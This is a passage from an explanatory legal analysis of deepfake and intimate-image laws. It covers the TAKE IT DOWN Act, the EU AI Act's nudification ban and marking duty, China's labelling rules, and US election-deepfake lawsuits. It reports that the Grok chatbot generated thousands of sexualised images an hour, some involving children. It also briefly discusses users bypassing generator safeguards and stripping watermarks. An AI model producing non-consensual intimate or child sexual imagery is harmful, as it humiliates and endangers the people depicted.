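Copies are a harder problem. Platforms usually find them by hashing, in which software reduces each image to a short code and searches for files with the same code. The FTC suggests that platforms use hashing to stop removed images from coming back, and share the codes with StopNCII.org, which helps other sites block the same images. Some kinds of hashing match only exact copies, while others also recognise an image after small changes. The Act requires platforms to remove only identical copies that they know about, so if someone crops the picture or adds a border, the victim may have to send a new request. A drug law that lists one molecule at a time has the same weakness, and changing a picture is far easier than changing a molecule. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, adds that it is uncertain what "reasonable efforts" to find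 copies involves.

A platform that does not reasonably comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC can also enforce the duty against non-profit organisations, over which it usually has no authority. Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and X, to remind them of the duty. When enforcement began on 19 May 2026, the agency opened a website where victims can report platforms (FTC, 2026).

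Within days, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, saying they appeared to have no process for removal requests. The removal duty may be hard to apply to these companies. A site that returns a picture only to the customer who ordered it is not obviously a forum for users' posts, so the FTC would probably have to show that the site makes non-consensual images available in the regular course of business. A removal process would also do little for a woman who does not know that a customer has uploaded her photograph.

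The FTC seems not to have sued any platform under the Act yet. In September it was still asking people to come forward if a platform had not responded within 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

### Over-removal and free speech

Civil liberties groups mostly agree that people who publish these images should be punished but object to the removal duty. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, agrees that non-consensual intimate images cause serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, told the journalist Brown that the Act would help a government hostile to speech censor lawful posts and monitor private messages.

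Critics mainly argue that the Act gives platforms an incentive to remove lawful images. A platform that wrongly leaves an image up risks a $53,088 penalty, but one that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable if it seemed apparent that the image had been published unlawfully. A removal request must include a statement about consent but no proof, and the 48-hour limit leaves little time to check. The Act sets no penalty for false requests and gives the person who posted the image no right to object. American copyright law, which also uses removal requests, provides for both. Someone could use a request to take down an adult performer's own work or a news photograph that includes nudity.

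This is less dramatic than it sounds because platforms could already remove almost anything they liked, and the Supreme Court has said that the First Amendment can protect such choices. The Act adds government pressure to remove content, and a court would examine that pressure.

Supporters answer that the Act is narrow. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in a memorandum (ARI, 2025) that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored and fills gaps in state and federal law. The highest courts of six states have upheld their own laws against publishing intimate images without consent, most of them under strict scrutiny, the most demanding First Amendment test. Those laws share important features with the federal crime, such as requiring knowledge or intent and exempting matters of public concern.

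Those rulings give the criminal part of the Act good support for genuine photographs and somewhat less for forgeries, since a fake reveals nothing private. They give almost no support for the removal duty, because the state laws had no such duty. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) reports that courts have said the First Amendment probably bars laws that make platforms remove content because of its subject. The government's best reply would be that the images belong to a category of speech it may punish. But the removal duty applies even without harm and has no exception for matters of public concern, so it covers some images that are lawful to publish.

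Platforms have another possible defence in Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not address how it interacts with Section 230. Greeno (2025), in the *North Carolina Journal of Law & Technology*, concludes that Section 230 does not bar the FTC from enforcing the Act's removal duty, although enforcement conflicts with some of Section 230's purposes.

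No court challenge to the Act itself had surfaced by early December 2026. The large platforms have little reason to bring one, since several supported the bill and removing an image costs them almost nothing. Users whose lawful posts disappear have more reason to sue, but may never learn that a request under the Act caused the removal. Shannon and Hernandez could still challenge the Act's criminal provisions in their own cases.

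In the closest lawsuit, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for such apps or for Musk, thinks the company is right that the ban is badly drafted and overbroad. The Minnesota law targets the technology that makes the images, so a ruling against it would not directly threaten the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets their publication.

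## The EU AI Act's intimate-image ban and marking duty

The European Union, like Minnesota, now targets the software that makes fake nudes. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates organisations that supply or use AI systems, and Article 5 lists the practices that the Act forbids altogether. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), a new ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate intimate material of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A grace period ended the same day for the Act's requirement that companies mark the output of their generative AI systems as artificial.

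Both rules depend on how content was made, so neither covers a fake made by hand. The ban also depends on what the material shows and how real it looks. The marking duty covers almost everything a generator produces, including harmless pictures.

### The Grok episode

xAI built its chatbot, Grok, into Elon Musk's social network X. By early January 2026 Grok was generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children, according to Euronews (2026). French prosecutors opened an investigation, and regulators in Britain, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and India used existing laws to put pressure on X. The Commission also opened a formal investigation, and X restricted what users could generate.

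X applied some restrictions only in certain countries. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that this could not work, because the harm does not depend on where the user is. Someone in a country without the block can make a fake of a British woman that reaches Britain within minutes.

The article argues more broadly that platform law assumes users make the content and the platform only hosts it. When the platform's own chatbot makes the images, removing posts and punishing users deals with one picture at a time while the generator keeps running. The article therefore favours treating the ability to produce such images on request as a product defect. The British offences and the TAKE IT DOWN Act leave this gap open because they mostly deal with people who make or publish images. The article also predicted that regulators would rely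 mainly on existing laws rather than new ones about AI, which was a fair description in January, before the EU passed a new AI law.

On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, called for a ban on AI nudity apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package the Commission had proposed a few months earlier to simplify the AI Act. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

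### What counts as realistic

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ban by adding two points to Article 5 of the AI Act. The point about adults covers systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to the generation itself.

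Legislators explained the word "realistic" in recital 12. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law, but recitals do not create obligations. Material is realistic if it depicts the person's face, voice or body in a credible, real-life manner. The setting need not be believable, and the body or voice need not match the person's own. Cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body are not realistic.

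Under this test, a nude of a politician standing on the moon is realistic if her body looks credible. A nude with "FAKE" stamped across a corner is most likely realistic too, because the stamp does not change how the body looks. The EU test is therefore closer to the British one than to the American one. However, the EU ban also covers sound, so it can apply to a cloned voice in a fake sex recording, whereas the British and American offences cover only pictures and film.

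Drawings of a recognisable colleague as a naked anime character remain outside the ban, as they do in Britain and the United States. Flawed images are harder to classify, because a generated image of a woman with six fingers arguably shows a physically impossible body, and a company could try to use that as a defence. The recital was probably written with monsters and caricatures in mind, but its wording does not exclude the argument.

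The ban also depends on which parts of the body the material shows. Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal none of these, unless they show sexual activity. Many of the 6,700 sexualised images an hour may fall outside the ban, because that category can include a woman edited into a bikini. The British offences also cover images of a person wearing only underwear.

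Minor edits are exempt too. Under the new Article 5(1b), a system does not "manipulate" intimate material if it does not increase the exposure of any intimate parts shown or alter the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 gives as examples changing the background, adding a heading and adjusting the contrast.

Read literally, this exemption would cover an app that puts a woman's face into an existing pornographic video, because the app exposes no more of the body and leaves the sexual activity unchanged. Recital 14 also describes the ban as limited to cases in which a system increases nudity or explicitness. A court would probably avoid this result by treating the video as newly generated material of the woman, who was not in the original. The recital's examples all involve touching up an existing picture, which supports the court's reading. But face swapping is one of the oldest ways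 to make these fakes, and the legislators could easily have mentioned it.

The part of the ban that covers children takes its definition from a 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse. It extends to wholly synthetic material, so unlike the American exception to free speech, it does not depend on a real child. It allows a defence under national law for people who generate such material legitimately. Under Recital 13, these include police investigators and people who test whether a system complies with the ban. The British government tried to solve the problem of how to allow such testing by amending its own bill.

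### The supplier and the user

Under the AI Act, a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. A provider also breaks the ban if the system's design or features make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

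An app that advertises that it can undress women in photographs meets the intended-purpose test. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the negotiations, called the law an "outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the vote. But a company may still offer a system that generates nudes of real people if it can reliably collect and demonstrate each person's consent, a condition few of today's nudify apps could meet.

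The foreseeable-outcome test is for general image generators, which have lawful uses. Recital 12 lists measures providers could take, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Article 5 itself is stricter and requires measures that "reliably prevent" it. If the ban had been in force in January, Grok would have been a fairly easy case, at least for images that showed nudity, because users repeatedly got such images just by asking.

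The rules are harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because a company cannot watch what people do with a model's files after releasing them. Recital 12 allows for this in determining which corrective measures are reasonable. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had asked for such protection, arguing that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model and builds a nudify app on it should be liable instead of the original developer. The phrase "significant technical modification" suggests a similar approach, but nobody has yet settled how much modification is significant. This matters because many of the nudifying programs that Ding and Suresh studied came from open-source models.

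A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. Making it by accident does not break the ban, nor does using a poorly protected system for something lawful. The ban does cover people who bypass a well-protected system's safeguards to make such material.

The Act calls users "deployers", however, and its definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. A man who uses an app on his own phone to make a fake nude of a colleague therefore does not break the ban. The rule for deployers would apply to someone who makes fakes to order for money with another company's generator. Private users fall under national criminal law, which Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann found still varied widely between member states. The British law against creating such images covers private users directly, whereas the EU has made it illegal to sell them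 the tool.

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudify app with a turnover of €200,000 would therefore risk at most €14,000, although the authorities could also order it off the market. Larger companies such as xAI risk much larger fines. The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national regulator, now has powers over AI systems built into the largest platforms, so it would probably handle a new case over Grok on X.

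### Objections to the ban

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the ban in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with eight other organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International. They accepted that the harm is severe but thought its ideas of intimacy and sexual content were too broad. They feared the ban could affect sex workers, consensual adult material, sexual health information and security research, and argued that nobody should be liable merely because a third party can misuse a general-purpose system.

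The law's text addresses some of this. It exempts material made with consent and material that shows no identifiable person, and a provider with adequate safeguards is not liable when someone gets around them. The groups' warning about over-filtering is harder to answer. A company that runs a general image generator cannot tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has agreed to a nude portrait. Since it risks a large fine only for filtering too little, its safest policy is to refuse every such request, including from adults who want pictures of themselves. Platforms under the American removal duty have a similar incentive to take down lawful images.

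The groups also objected to how the ban became law. Under Article 112, the Commission reviews the list of forbidden practices every year and can propose additions. The legislators instead used a bill about simplification and deadlines, without properly consulting the people affected. The legislators could reply that the ban applied within eleven months of the Grok episode. But on the day it took effect, the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines to explain it, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Companies had to comply with the open standard of "reasonable and adequate" before they had official advice on what it means.

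Another complaint is that the Act forbids companies to put these systems on the EU market but still lets a company based in the EU develop one and sell it elsewhere. Just Security's objection to X's country-by-country restrictions applies here too, since fakes made abroad still reach viewers in the EU.

### The duty to mark

A marking duty requires AI output to be labeled as artificial, either visibly or in a form that software can read. Article 50 of the AI Act imposes both kinds of duty on different parties.

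Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". This duty has applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban. Companies got better warning of this rule than of the ban, because the Commission adopted its final guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July.

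Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The Act defines a deepfake by both how it was made and what it shows. AI must have generated or manipulated the content, and the content must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. An AI picture of a dragon therefore needs a machine-readable mark but no visible label, while an AI picture of a flood in Paris that never happened needs both if a business publishes it. A private person who posts the flood picture on a personal account is not a deployer and does not have to label it.

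*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) compares this definition with one in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law lists prominent markings among the measures the largest platforms can take against deceptive media. Its definition is similar but refers to "generated or manipulated" content without mentioning AI, so it also covers a convincing fake that someone edited by hand. The two laws treat such a fake differently because the AI Act regulates AI, while the Digital Services Act regulates what people see on platforms.

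### How much AI is enough

Much of what people post is partly AI-made. Sekwenz gives the example of a video with AI subtitles, automatic filters, a corrected voice or an edited background. The Act exempts from the marking duty systems that perform an "assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter what the user put in. This clearly covers a phone that brightens a photograph, but it is less clear whether it covers one that replaces a grey sky with a sunset.

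The Commission asked experts to draft a code of practice on marking and labelling. Their March 2026 draft proposed two icons: "AI GENERATED" for content with no human contribution apart from the prompt, and "AI MODIFIED" for human-made content partly altered with AI. The second icon would apply to both a news photograph with a tidied background and one with a swapped face. The draft lets publishers add details about what the AI changed, which would help viewers who look for them.

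American legislators have had the same difficulty. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, collected 43 bills and laws on disclosing AI content from the start of 2022 to January 2025. All but one were American, and only seven had become law. Forty of the 43 fall into four groups according to what brings content within their scope:

| Content counts if AI | Bills and laws | Example |
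|---|---|---|
| Had any part in making it | 17 | A New York bill on content made "in whole or in part" with AI |
| Played a substantial part, often with no further definition | 8 | A Wisconsin law |
| Changed the meaning a reasonable person would take from it | 5 | A US Senate bill |
| Made it look authentic when it is not | 10 | A California law |

The broadest wording covers almost any recent photograph, since most phone cameras use AI to adjust the picture, often without the owner's knowledge. It also covers text run through a modern spelling checker. If most content carried an AI label, viewers would learn little from seeing one.

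Legislators who tried to narrow the wording mostly turned to other kinds of test. A definition based on changed meaning is close to an effect test, and one based on false authenticity is a resemblance test. Fábrega and colleagues point out that under the authenticity wording, clearly fake content needs no disclosure, even if it is a pornographic deepfake.

### Whether marks survive

Companies mark files in two main ways. One is to attach a signed record of how the file was made. The leading format is Content Credentials, maintained by C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. Cryptography protects the record against forgery, but the record is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A user can easily remove it before posting, as *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out. Social media platforms also routinely strip such records from uploaded files, according to *From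 AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, so an honest user can lose the record just by posting a file.

The other way is a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself that software can detect but people cannot. Watermarks last longer. The survey reports that Google's image watermark, SynthID, survives more than 99 percent of common edits, but that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the system behind it. Text is harder to watermark, because a paraphrase can destroy the pattern and a very short answer has no room for one.

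Fábrega and colleagues are more pessimistic than the survey about how well marks survive ordinary use, and note that routine processing such as compressing an image can often remove one. This may be partly because the two considered different watermarks, since the survey's table shows wide variation. Both support the view that good image watermarks will usually survive when no one is trying to remove them.

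Marks also help only if someone can read them. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, examined the marks on files generated with several companies' tools before the December deadline. A video from Google's Gemini had a signed record, an invisible watermark and a visible one, while an image from Meta had only a plain metadata tag. The researchers then uploaded the files to four social media platforms to see whether labels appeared within 24 hours. A platform that checks for one company's watermark will miss a file that carries only another company's tag, which is why Article 50 requires marks to be interoperable.

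Platforms' own reports suggest that labelling is a small part of how they handle synthetic media. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their reasons for restricting what users post. Sekwenz examined 153 million reports in the "Synthetic Media" category from September 2023 to April 2026. About 130 million concerned removals, 19 million concerned posts made less visible, and only 1.4 million, under 1 percent, concerned labels. These figures count reports rather than separate posts, and a post in this category was not necessarily restricted because it was synthetic. Platforms may also add many labels that they never report.

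Labels can also be wrong. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's warning labels on COVID-19 videos, in which 37.3 percent of the videos researchers checked were harmless but carried a warning. If platforms make similar mistakes with AI labels, people will see genuine news footage marked as artificial.

### China's labelling rules

China started earlier and put duties on more people. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a binding national standard, as The Regulatory Review's *To Prompt a Butterfly* describes. The measures require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn users when they find one. The measures also forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels.

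The AI Act does not require platforms to look for marks, and its marking duty does not forbid users to remove them. China's requirement that platforms look for marks gets the information from the company that marks a file to the viewer who needs it, but its ban on removal is riskier. Seven of the American bills that Fábrega and colleagues studied contained such a ban, and they warn that it could make criminals of people who compress a picture or researchers who test how strong watermarks are. China bans only malicious removal, which protects people who compress pictures better than it protects researchers.

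In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order encouraged federal agencies to develop marking standards but required nothing of private companies. President Trump rescinded it. California has passed a law that requires certain providers to put hidden marks in their output and to offer the public a tool for detecting them, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation.

### The case for provenance rules

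Marking rules avoid most of the questions that make the other laws difficult. A company can mark every picture its system generates without asking who is in it, whether that person agreed or whether anyone will suffer, and no regulator has to judge whether it is satire. In Kaplow's terms this is a rule, which suits conduct that happens millions of times a day. It can still be hard to decide whether the duty covers a particular editing tool, but a mistake matters less here than in a criminal trial because the likely result is a missing or unnecessary mark.

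The law also has to give companies an incentive to mark their output, because the market does not. OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but decided not to use it. Its stated concerns included false alarms and how easily people could remove the mark, but Fábrega and colleagues also mention a survey in which 30 percent of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output. A company that marks its output may lose customers to competitors that don't, and a duty on all of them removes that disadvantage.

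Marks can also help with tracing. The draft code encourages providers to record which system made a file, when, and what kind of change it made. If a fake nude of a schoolgirl appears online, a surviving mark could lead the police to the company that generated it and perhaps to the customer. A mark would be weaker evidence on the American legal question of whether an abuse image involved a real child, because people use generators to alter photographs as well as invent scenes. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that watermarks are more useful for studying the whole supply of content than for proving one file's origin. For example, researchers could estimate how many of the pictures circulating after an earthquake came from a generator, even if some people had removed the marks.

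The best argument for marking is that it addresses content that is lawful but deceptive. A fake photograph of a flood defames nobody and contains no nudity, so a law against harmful images would normally not cover it. Neither would a fraud law if nobody asked for money. People may still believe the photograph and change their travel plans, or distrust the next real one. A mark lets them find out that it is fake without an official having to ban it.

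Marking does little to help a woman shown in a fake nude. A nudify app could comply with Article 50 by marking every image, and the images would still humiliate her, so the EU needed the ban as well. Marking also does nothing about fakes that people make by hand, and viewers who rely on marks may mistake an unmarked fake for a real photograph.

Signed records may work better for authentic photographs. Some camera makers now support the C2PA format, which lets photographers attach a record when they take a picture. A news photographer has reason to keep that record, while someone spreading a fake has reason to strip it. The record would also help answer a politician who dismisses genuine footage as AI-generated.

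## US state laws on election deepfakes

The European Union's main response to fakes that deceive people without showing nudity is to require a label. Several American states go further near elections, forbidding or penalising fakes that might harm a candidate or mislead voters. Their definitions therefore depend partly on how the content affects people's beliefs.

Much of the litigation stems from one video. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political commentary as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign video in which an AI-generated voice made Vice President Kamala Harris say things she had never said. He labelled it "PARODY", but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody. According to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, California Governor Gavin Newsom found Musk's post misleading and signed a bill to outlaw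 such videos.

### What the laws forbid

In 2024 California passed AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute election fakes, and AB 2655, which applied to the platforms that host them. AB 2839 covered "materially deceptive" images, video and sound about candidates, officials and voting equipment, according to Judge John Mendez's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Anyone who received such material could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Candidates could publish fakes of themselves, and anyone could publish satire, but both kinds of material needed a disclaimer. AB 2655 required X and other large platforms to block "materially deceptive content" about California elections during set periods, according to *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on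 Digitally Altered Videos* (Adams, 2025).

Minnesota's 2023 statute makes it a crime to share a deepfake in the 90 days before an election without the depicted person's consent. A state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. The statute's text appears in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 applies to advertisements in election years. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii reproduces the act in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

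The three laws on distributors combine the tests in different ways:

| Element | California, AB 2839 | Minnesota | Hawaii, Act 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | "Digitally created or modified" | A recording, image or "technological representation" | Made with AI or other "digital technology" |
| Resemblance | A reasonable person would take it for an authentic record | A reasonable person would believe the speech or conduct was real | A reasonable viewer or listener would believe it |
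| Effect | "Reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result | None, but the sharer must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result | A risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote, which the distributor recklessly disregards |

The provenance elements exclude very little. None of the three laws is limited to AI, and AB 2839 would cover a photograph edited on a phone. The resemblance elements are similar. The main difference is in the last row. California's effect element is a prediction, so nobody had to show that any voter believed the video. Minnesota requires intent instead, which is easier to apply. This does not narrow the law much, because most people who post about a campaign want to influence the result.

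### The California rulings

Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked California's AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, weeks after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Mendez said that most of the law "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Emmons, *Judge blocks Gavin Newsom's AI censorship bill as violation of First Amendment*). The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour, then joined the case, and X challenged a related California law, AB 2655.

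In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both laws, on different grounds. He struck down AB 2655 first, on 5 August. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that he found the whole statute preempted by Section 230, the federal liability shield for platforms. That result did not depend on the wording of "materially deceptive", so a state could define deepfakes very narrowly and still lose if it ordered platforms to take down what their users post. Congress wrote Section 230 and can make exceptions to it, so the ruling does not directly threaten the removal duty in the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act.

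On 29 August Mendez held AB 2839 invalid on its face under the First Amendment and also found it too vague. His order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement by California.

### Minnesota's law, still in force

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted Musk's version of the Harris video. In January 2025 the trial judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal on 9 February 2026 without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

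The Eighth Circuit held that Kohls lacked standing because he had not shown that the law threatened him. It reasoned that a video labelled as parody cannot lead a reasonable person to believe it is real, so his videos were not deepfakes under the statute. Kohls also argued that the law would scare other people out of sharing his work, but the judges noted that users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and that he had no evidence of anyone holding back.

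Franson did have standing, because she had shared the video without a label and a reasonable viewer might have believed it. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she herself had voted for. Her lawyers told the appeals court that they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, and the judges replied that providing it was not their job. They later refused to rehear the case. The trial court is holding it for possible coordination with a similar suit by X.

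X filed that suit in April 2025 (Karnowski, *Elon Musk defends political deepfakes on X in latest free speech battle*, 2025). The court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal was over, but let the company argue that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That argument had worked against California's law, which placed a duty on platforms, whereas Minnesota's law punishes whoever shares a deepfake with the forbidden intent. In December 2025 Judge Provinzino held that X lacked standing because it had not shown that it ever shares deepfakes to influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her description of X as "agnostic" about why its users post them.

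X has since amended its complaint. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has asked the court to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

Minnesota can therefore keep enforcing its law, but no court has endorsed it. The law's resemblance requirement excluded a satirist who labels his work, and its intent requirement excluded a platform that doesn't care what its users post. These limits would also help Minnesota if a judge reached the First Amendment question, though the law would still cover much political speech.

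### Strict scrutiny and counter-speech

Both sides in the California case agreed that AB 2839 had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. This test applies to laws that single out speech by its content, as AB 2839 did by covering only false depictions of certain topics, such as candidates and ballots.

Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that harmed a candidate's chances but not fakes that improved them. The government may almost never favour one viewpoint over another, so for Mendez this finding settled the facial challenge. California argued that he should weigh the law's lawful applications against its unlawful ones, as the Supreme Court had required in the 2024 cases about state social media laws. He replied that there was nothing to weigh, because a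 law that discriminates by viewpoint does so in every application.

California compared AB 2839 with laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Mendez thought it went well beyond both. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and defamation law protects reputations, not "electoral prospects". The person who sues for either is normally the one who was harmed, but AB 2839 let any recipient sue. He also cited *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, for the principle that the Constitution protects even some deliberate lies.

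Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest. The state had pointed to robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary, and its expert testified that political deepfakes can influence voters and reduce their trust in election results. The law failed because Mendez thought California had other ways to protect that interest. People can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and the state could pay for public education or rely on counter-speech, meaning replies, corrections and fact-checks.

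California's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to correct. The plaintiffs' expert cited the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, the corrections that X's users write under misleading posts, as working alternatives. Mendez found that California had not shown these would fail. The burden of proof mattered a great deal, because the plaintiffs did not have to show that corrections reach the people who saw the fake.

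His point about existing lawsuits is less convincing. A defamation case can take years, which is too late to help a candidate damaged by a fake in the last week of a campaign. AB 2839 let people seek a court order as well as damages. An order could come quickly enough to help, but that speed is also risky because a judge would have to decide within days whether a political video was deceptive.

Minnesota submitted two expert declarations to show that counter-speech is not enough. One cited an article that did not exist. Attorney General Keith Ellison admitted that the expert's use of ChatGPT had produced the false references, and the judge excluded the declaration.

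### Satire and compelled labels

California argued that its law did not threaten satire because satire does not pretend to be an authentic record. Mendez disagreed, since ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones and the state had earlier said that a voter might believe the Harris video.

The two courts treated the same video in opposite ways under very similar resemblance tests. The Eighth Circuit started from the label Kohls had put on it. Mendez asked whether the voice sounded real and whether the video carried the specific disclaimer AB 2839 required, which it did not. The Eighth Circuit's approach is better for the satirist, but it puts the risk on people who repost the work. Musk shared the video without Kohls's label, so Franson may have broken the law by reposting a video that was lawful when Kohls posted it.

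The required disclaimer raised a separate constitutional problem. A satirist had to state that the media had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody", in letters so large that they would often fill the screen. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and Mendez wrote that the label "would kill the joke". California compared the requirement to rules that make campaign advertisements identify who paid for them, which courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected the comparison because satire is creative work and the label would drown out its message.

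The state then offered to drop the rule on letter size. Mendez answered that what remained would require labels on jokes but not on fakes whose makers meant to deceive. That objection applies to how California wrote its exception, so a short label on all realistic election fakes would avoid it. Such a law would still compel political speech and face strict scrutiny in his court, as would a rule like the EU's Article 50 if a state applied it to political satire.

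### Predicting what voters will think

Mendez also held AB 2839 void for vagueness, because whether a video is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate depends on who watches it. His example was a fake in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please her supporters and repel everyone else. At the hearing, he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, and the lawyer would not take a position.

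The Hawaii case has an even better example. Dawn O'Brien, one of the plaintiffs, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green. An endorsement normally helps a candidate, but O'Brien opposed Green and knew her post might persuade people not to vote for him.

Effect tests for drugs have done much better in court than those for election deepfakes. Appeals courts have mostly upheld the US Analogue Act, even where experts disagreed. Part of the reason is that a video's effect on beliefs, unlike a drug's action on the body, depends on the viewer's politics. No laboratory can isolate that effect from everything else that happens in a campaign, so even after the election, nobody could say how many votes one video had changed.

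This difference is limited, because juries in defamation cases regularly decide whether a false statement would damage someone's reputation, which is also a question about other people's beliefs. "Electoral prospects" is a vaguer idea than reputation, but a jury could probably decide whether a fake showing a candidate taking a bribe would harm them.

The kind of speech matters more. When Parliament banned psychoactive substances, it could treat a change in someone's mental state as the harm to prevent, because nobody has a constitutional right to sell them. Changing voters' minds is the purpose of political speech, so a state cannot treat it as a harm in itself. The state has to show that deception caused the change and that the deception did some further damage. Mendez found that a likelihood of damage was not enough. In *Ashcroft*, the Supreme Court had likewise held that a remote link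 to child abuse did not justify a ban on computer-made images.

### Hawaii, Montana and narrower laws

Hawaii's law was less one-sided than California's because it also covered deepfakes that risked changing how people vote in either direction. Judge Shanlyn Park still struck it down on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply again for the election season. She found that it discriminated by content and by speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026). She also found it too vague because it required no actual harm and left the assessment of risk to the "value judgments and biases of the enforcement agency" (quoted by the Standing for Freedom Center).

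Montana's 2025 law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), and applied only in the 60 days before voting began. Its sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, defended it as a disclosure rule in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026).

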